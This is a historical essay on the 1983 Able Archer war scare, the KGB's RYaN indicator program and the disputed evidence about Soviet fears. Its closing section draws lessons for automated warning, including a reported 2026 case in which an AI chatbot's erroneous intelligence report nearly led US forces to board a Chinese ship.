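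No public record found so far links a score from the KGB's computer model to any decision in November 1983. The only known score dates from 1984, and no RYaN report from the month of the exercise has become public. There is no evidence for Steve Blank's claim, made in *Defense One* in 2021 and noted by Miles, that computer models brought the superpowers close to accidental war.

### Fear or propaganda

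In a special estimate of May 1984, American intelligence agencies denied that Soviet leaders saw "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". They repeated the judgement in August in almost the same words. They thought Soviet talk of war was propaganda meant to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements. Their main military argument was that Moscow had alerted only selected air units, when a government expecting a nuclear attack would have readied far more.

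PFIAB found this argument flawed because analysts had assumed that a unit's readiness was unchanged when they had no information about it. The alert might therefore have appeared limited to a few air units partly because the United States had not seen all of it. Some intelligence officials also told the board that Moscow could have been quietly preparing to defend itself while trying not to provoke the attack it feared. That is possible but hard to test, because on this view a lack of visible preparations would also count as a sign of fear.

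In June 1984, CIA director William Casey gave Reagan an assessment that differed from his own agencies' estimate. He argued for separating gestures that required little sacrifice from those that required a lot. The Soviet Union had delayed troop rotations, called up more reservists and stopped using military transport to bring in the harvest. Casey thought these measures suggested that at least part of the fear was genuine, because they sacrificed money, food and goodwill. McFarlane doubted it, wondering why the Soviets had not raised the matter through diplomats if they were so frightened.

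In 1990 PFIAB agreed with Casey. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to preempt a NATO strike or to counterattack. But it called the depth of the concern "difficult to gauge", a caveat that people who cite its report as proof of a near war tend to omit.

### The case from Eastern archives

Miles mainly objects that historians have treated American documents, which can show what Americans thought the Soviets believed, as evidence of what the Soviets did believe. Kramer had already used Eastern sources in a 2013 German-language chapter whose title calls the episode a "non-crisis". Miles builds on that work with East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records.

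The Politburo's behaviour is the strongest part of the sceptics' case. When Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, the Politburo held an emergency meeting the next day. Its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. On 24 November it discussed mainly the economy, and decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace. Yuri Andropov was too ill to attend meetings, but according to his security detail, no advisers rushed to his bedside during the exercise. It is hard to believe that these leaders thought they had just escaped a nuclear attack. The minutes are weaker evidence of what Ustinov and his generals discussed during the exercise.

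Some of the other documents are weaker evidence. The East German defence minister calmly briefed his party leader about Able Archer, but he did so on 14 September, almost two months before the exercise began. An East German military overview explains that the rehearsed nuclear war did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. Its title names a different forthcoming exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83, though Miles says the overview covers both. These papers show that the East Germans knew what to expect, but not how anyone reacted in November. A Czechoslovak intelligence report is more useful because it was written afterwards and devotes barely more than a page to Able Archer.

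Miles also writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use. He argues that frightened commanders would hardly have relaxed then, when the exercise could best have hidden a real attack. The dates are too uncertain to make this strong evidence. PFIAB says the flight suspension lasted until 10 November, and elsewhere in the same article Miles gives 7 to 11 November as the period of nuclear use.

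Retired Soviet officials mostly support the sceptics. Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered great tension in 1983 but said there was never a war scare. Sergei Akhromeev, then Ogarkov's deputy, denied that there had been a general alert. Another former officer said some missile bases had raised their alert level and held launch drills, but the crews heard it was because of the November holiday. Barrass adds that the General Staff had a military reason for calm, because it expected a surprise attack to begin with Pershing II missiles and none had yet arrived in West Germany. The older Pershings there could fly at most 740 kilometres.

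### Replies to the sceptics

Jones answered Barrass by applying Barrass's own rule that statements made at the time should count for more than later ones. In spring 1984 some British intelligence officers saw "an unprecedented Soviet reaction" to Able Archer, and Thatcher told her ministers to consider how to prevent Moscow from overreacting through a misunderstanding. This shows that there was already concern in the West in 1984. But the evidence is still a Western view of Soviet fears, and, as Barrass replied, it drew partly on Gordievsky.

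Both sides have quoted Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters. He reported that NATO was not preparing for war, and the sceptics think this reassured the East. But in 2015 he said that the Soviets had been "completely convinced" that the exercise was cover for a nuclear strike. Rupp was in Brussels, so he is a much better witness to what NATO was doing than to the mood in Moscow.

The best reply from a Soviet source is Colonel L. V. Levadov's February 1984 article in *Military Thought*, then a confidential journal. Levadov wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had come so close to real combat conditions that it was difficult to tell training from preparation for large-scale aggression. He was writing for fellow officers, so the article is hard to dismiss as propaganda. But he was describing a whole year of exercises, and an officer could find the two hard to tell apart without believing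 that an attack was coming.

Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account but asks how much it proves about nuclear stability. If Able Archer was a familiar exercise that Soviet observers understood, it did little to test anyone's judgement, and its peaceful end does not show that a more serious shock would have ended peacefully too.

The disagreement has continued into 2026. In October the journalist Michael Dobbs published *The Six Minute War* (2026), a chronological account of the crisis. Jeffrey Lewis, who works on international security at Stanford, praises the book in *Unfriendly Exchange* (2026), a review in *The American Scholar*, but notes that Dobbs mentions those who call the crisis a myth only in passing, to dismiss them. Lewis suspects that there was a war scare, but only on the Soviet side. He writes that nobody at the time experienced the events in the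 tidy order of a narrative, and that the Americans understood what had happened only slowly.

The two camps often argue about different things. There is good evidence of an unusual Soviet air alert, and reasonable evidence that intelligence officers had orders to look for an attack. There is very little evidence that the political leadership came close to ordering a preemptive strike. It is still unclear how seriously the military command took the danger during those few days.

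### A record opened and partly closed again

PFIAB began its investigation because of Perroots's memorandum, but for decades the public could read neither the memorandum nor the board's report. The National Security Archive sought the report for 12 years before an interagency appeals panel released most of it in October 2015. In February 2021 the State Department published a transcription of the memorandum in a volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its official documentary history. Miles's first article had appeared in 2020, so he discussed the memorandum in his second.

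The Archive then asked the CIA for a copy of the original and sued when the agency refused. District Judge James Boasberg ruled that the CIA did not have to release it, because the agency "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure" by the State Department. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2024. According to the Archive, neither court ordered the State Department to withdraw what it had already published.

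In 2025 the department nonetheless reissued the volume online without 15 pages on Able Archer and without telling readers. The missing pages held the memorandum, the CIA's reply to it and a note of McFarlane's recollections from 1988, although the lawsuit had concerned only the memorandum. An official told the *Washington Post* that the department had removed the pages because of the rulings and "was not required to provide public notice". According to the *Post*, this was the first known case of the department removing declassified documents from a published volume of the series.

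On 14 November 2025 the Archive put copies of the 15 pages back online. In the note on McFarlane, McFarlane recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that neither should influence American policy. The Archive contrasts this with Reagan's diary entry for 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise. Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them, but he did not mention Able Archer.

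The Archive also published a CIA study for the first time, *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of Nuclear Initiation*. PFIAB had cited the study, under a nearly identical title, as an example of analysts starting to take the war scare more seriously by 1986. The study describes a Soviet doctrine that strongly favored striking first once a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent, and assesses that the Pershing II had added to the incentive to do so. It leaves open how far parts of the Soviet security services had created or exploited the scare for their own purposes, or "to what degree it represented a real fear of imminent nuclear war".

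## What the case shows about automated warning

The case mainly shows what officials accepted as a warning and how they added up reports, and both problems remain when software does the adding. It cannot show how a machine might start a war by mistake, because no public record shows a computer raising an alarm in November 1983. PFIAB explicitly drew one lesson, about the consequences of being wrong, and Soviet officers drew another, about misleading indicators. The other lessons are inferences from the surviving papers.

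### A measure of power read as a measure of danger

According to PFIAB, the KGB's model was supposed to "objectively measure the correlation of forces" and also to give warning. Comparing two countries requires statistics, but a warning also requires an assumption about what the stronger country will do with its advantage. The KGB built that assumption into its thresholds of 60 and 40, so a Politburo member who saw only the monthly score would not have seen the assumption.

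The score hid the assumption behind it, though this is an inference from the board's description and not the board's own conclusion. To turn the score into a forecast, the KGB would have needed to know how often a nuclear power with two and a half times its rival's strength launches a surprise attack, and there was no such history to consult. An article that American officials circulated in November 1983, quoted by Schaefer and colleagues, called the results of a similar Soviet method "highly objective, empirically provable and readily adaptable to modern data processing". Two clerks with the same data might well have calculated the same score, but their agreement would not have been evidence of Ronald Reagan's intentions.

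The record does not show that this flaw did much harm, since Soviet leaders seem not to have acted on the score. Analysts can also overlook a premise when no score is involved. PFIAB warned American analysts against mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as they do. They knew that the United States was not going to start a war, and could easily assume that the Kremlin knew it too.

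### One fact, counted three times

Oleg Gordievsky, quoted by Schaefer and colleagues, called RYaN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Besides alarming Moscow, the circle could have distorted how the evidence was added up, although that is an inference and not Gordievsky's argument.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of an attack in a given fortnight at 1 in 1,000, and that a certain sign appears before 90 percent of attacks and in 10 percent of peaceful fortnights. In 1,000 fortnights, the analyst would expect to see the sign about 0.9 times before an attack and 99.9 times in peace. Seeing it once therefore raises the chance of an attack about ninefold, from 0.1 percent to 0.9/100.8, or about 0.9 percent. The sign is still far more likely to be a false alarm, because peaceful fortnights are so much more common than attacks.

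Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same answer by multiplying the odds of 1 to 999 by nine. An analyst with several independent signs of this strength can multiply by nine for each. The table shows the result of doing this with one fact received several times.

| Times counted | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 9 to 999 | 0.9% |
| Twice | 81 to 999 | 7.5% |
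| Three times | 729 to 999 | 42% |

The right answer is 0.9 percent in every row. Two more reports of the same blood drive may make the analyst more certain that it took place, but they don't make the drive more likely to be a preparation for war.

The KGB's plans of 1984 would have made it easy to count the same report more than once. According to Wolf's record of the August talks, Lev Shapkin of the KGB wanted "overlaps" between the allied intelligence services in some areas. Selected officers abroad were to send their reports both to the head of foreign intelligence and to the unit that directed them. Before raw intelligence reached the section monitoring the indicators, staff were to remove anything that could identify the source. This protected agents, but an analyst who cannot see where reports come from cannot tell whether three reports come from three sources or one. No surviving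 paper shows that the KGB calculated a probability or counted a particular report more than once.

Different signs can also have a single cause. Jones points out that several entries in the KGB's 1984 catalogue match what NATO had done the previous autumn. The United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence during Autumn Forge. In Able Archer, staffs put on protective gear, moved to an alternate headquarters and used a new format for nuclear release messages. If large exercises regularly produce such signs together, seeing all of them is not much more alarming than seeing one. A program that multiplied by nine for each sign would exaggerate the danger even if every report were accurate.

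### The cost of rejecting the truth

PFIAB drew its lesson from the American estimates of 1984, which had confidently dismissed the war scare. The board wanted analysts to set out each major interpretation and weight it by both the probability that it was correct and the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

PFIAB suggested three interpretations of the war scare but gave no numbers. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the method works.

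| Interpretation | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow had not changed its strategic thinking and was using propaganda to slow the American build-up and divide NATO | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the threat in a power struggle or to excuse a poor economy | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Soviet leaders believed that the United States might be seeking superiority in order to strike first | 20% | 100 | 20 |

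The least likely interpretation deserves the most attention here because wrongly rejecting it would be so dangerous. The board thought an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have judged one of the other two most likely, but believed this would have been a mistake.

The board thought analysts could seldom know the answers to the most important questions and should offer a few possibilities with rough probabilities. It was not asking for rival teams to argue for their favourite answers. The board's advice holds up even if Simon Miles is right that Soviet leaders were never very frightened, because analysts in 1984 could not see the Politburo's minutes and still had to tell the president how much to worry.

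But applied carelessly, the method would justify RYaN, because the KGB was also guarding against an event that was improbable and would have been catastrophic to miss. The limit on this reasoning is the harm done by acting on a false alarm, a third quantity that the board's two weights do not include. Suppose that being caught unprepared does 99 times as much harm as a needless precaution, and that the precaution would prevent all of that harm. The precaution is then worth taking once the chance of attack exceeds 1 percent.

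A mistaken preemptive strike would start the war it was meant to prevent. If that is as bad as missing a real attack, then even a strike certain to prevent the enemy's attack makes no sense when the probability of that attack is below 50 percent. In the earlier example, counting the same fact three times brings the analyst's estimate close to 50 percent, and counting it a fourth time raises the estimate to 87 percent.

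### Shapkin's case for a shorter list

When Shapkin warned in August 1984 about "the problem of not getting deceived", he was referring to the large number of enemy measures and the indicators pointing to them. Because so many American forces were permanently on alert, an attack would not necessarily trigger every indicator on the list. According to Wolf's note, Shapkin wanted the list to include only signs that were indispensable for a surprise attack.

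Tracking the steps that an attack requires would have given the KGB a way to cancel an alarm, because evidence that nobody has taken such a step is evidence against an attack. The absence of a blood drive proves very little, since an attacker could do without one. But the one step an attacker could not skip was the political decision, and the KGB had no agent placed to report it. The catalogue that the KGB issued three months later still listed museum closures and the slaughter of livestock as warning signs.

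As another, more practical precaution, the KGB planned to give officers abroad tasks derived from the list, but not the list itself. This was partly for secrecy and partly to avoid boilerplate, since officers who had not seen the expected answers would be less likely to send them back.

Jones thinks that Shapkin and Markus Wolf, the Stasi's spy chief, clearly feared that a false warning could lead Soviet forces to strike first, but Wolf's note does not mention preemption. Jones also attributes to Wolf the remark that somebody must constantly assess whether events "actually constitute a crisis". That remark comes from an attachment about the KGB's new RYaN division, and Wolf may only have been recording the KGB's plans. Still, the note shows that officers near the top of the operation knew its indicators could mislead them.

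### An alarm with a deadline

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, computers at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites indicated a missile approaching from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warnings false. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radars had also detected nothing after several minutes. Accounts differ on whether he informed his superiors. Investigators later traced the error to a rare alignment between sunlight on high clouds and the satellites' orbits.

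Petrov was dealing with tactical warning, which can be tested quickly because a real missile would have come into radar view and then exploded within about half an hour. The radars could not see over the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection meant little at first but more as time passed. Radar also worked differently from the satellites, and sunlight on clouds would not have produced a false echo. Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles was weaker, since an attack aimed only at Soviet leaders might have used just a few.

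The contrast with RYaN is an inference, but the two kinds of warning allow different checks. A quiet week does not disprove a report that NATO may be preparing for war, because NATO may have postponed the attack. The KGB assumed that 7 to 10 days would pass between a decision to attack and the strike. That could have set a deadline for checking an alarm, but only if the alarm was tied to a particular decision. A score of 39 from the computer model would have had no deadline, so it could have stayed at 39 for years without an attack and nobody could have shown that the warning was wrong.

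A second KGB residency did not provide the independent check that a second sensor can, because it was looking for the same signs as the first and could be reading the same newspapers. Rainer Rupp, the East German spy inside NATO headquarters, came closer to providing one.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four people familiar with it.

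The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to CNN's findings, summarised in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Its familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, well-founded intelligence.

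Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying. One anonymous source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement of what a boarding might have led to.

In both cases, the way a weak claim was presented made it look more credible. The London residency had sent a newspaper story to Moscow as a top-priority cable, and the American analyst's report looked as if it had gone through the normal checks. The cases have little else in common. The American report was false about the cargo, whereas the blood drive and the cruise missile exercise really happened, though Moscow might have misread what they meant. CNN's account does not suggest that headquarters had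 been demanding alarming reports, and one look at the evidence settled the matter. The chatbot also took part in the analysis, while no document shows that the KGB's computer analyzed agents' reports.

Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that all this happened "under direct human supervision". This is a fair objection to the view that having a person in the process is enough of a safeguard. Several people acted on the report before anyone checked its basis, although people also stopped the operation.

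### When the facts are right

Accurate information can be dangerous too, according to Slovic and Lin (2026) in their *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike, by delivering warnings and interpretations faster than leaders can digest them and aggravating ordinary weaknesses of human judgement. In one hypothetical example, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack. RYaN provides real examples of the same problem, though the information came from newspapers rather than an AI.

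Their main evidence is about what they call psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city could end the war sooner, without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among people told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent among those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent.

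The experiment is good evidence that accurate casualty figures do not guarantee sober choices, and that the options offered affect what people choose. It is weaker evidence about warning, because the participants were ordinary citizens choosing how to end a war already under way. They did not have to judge whether an attack was coming or use an AI system. Slovic and Lin conclude that leaders need institutional checks on their own worst impulses, and that more accurate information alone will not be enough.

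American policy has so far focused on the decision to launch. A senior official told Politico in 2025 that the administration supported "the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons", according to the technology news site Futurism. The same Politico article, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025), quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and communications. Human control of the launch order would not prevent a bad warning from reaching the person who gives it.

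### The case for better analysis

RYaN's documented failures were mostly human and bureaucratic rather than computational: rushed requirements, officers afraid to contradict Moscow, and a growing list of indicators. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Benjamin Fischer suspects that the KGB and the Stasi may have been "slow rolling" the work while giving an impression of urgency. The Stasi took more than a year after its 1985 order to set up a situation centre.

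Peter W. Singer, who writes on war and technology, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. The events of 1983 give some support to the view that better analysis could make one less likely. Soviet engineers dealt with the fault behind Petrov's false alarm by checking the satellites' data against data from a satellite in a different orbit. Software could have checked whether British blood drives were more frequent than usual, detected that two urgent cables came from the same news story, and compared Able Archer with earlier years' exercises to identify what was new.

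These are inferences about what good software could do, and they depend on the information people give it. No program can trace two reports to one newspaper if staff have already removed the source. A program that scored reports higher for matching the indicator list would have repeated the officers' mistake much faster. Shapkin wanted to evaluate reports in real time, but the KGB's slowness may have left time for doubts to emerge.

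Some of the improvement did not require a computer. In a summary of Able Archer 87, published by Schaefer and colleagues, the KGB noted that NATO had "simulated" the move from peace to war and had practised nuclear consultations "in the context of the exercise". With this wording, the KGB reported alarming activity and also gave readers in Moscow the innocent explanation for it.
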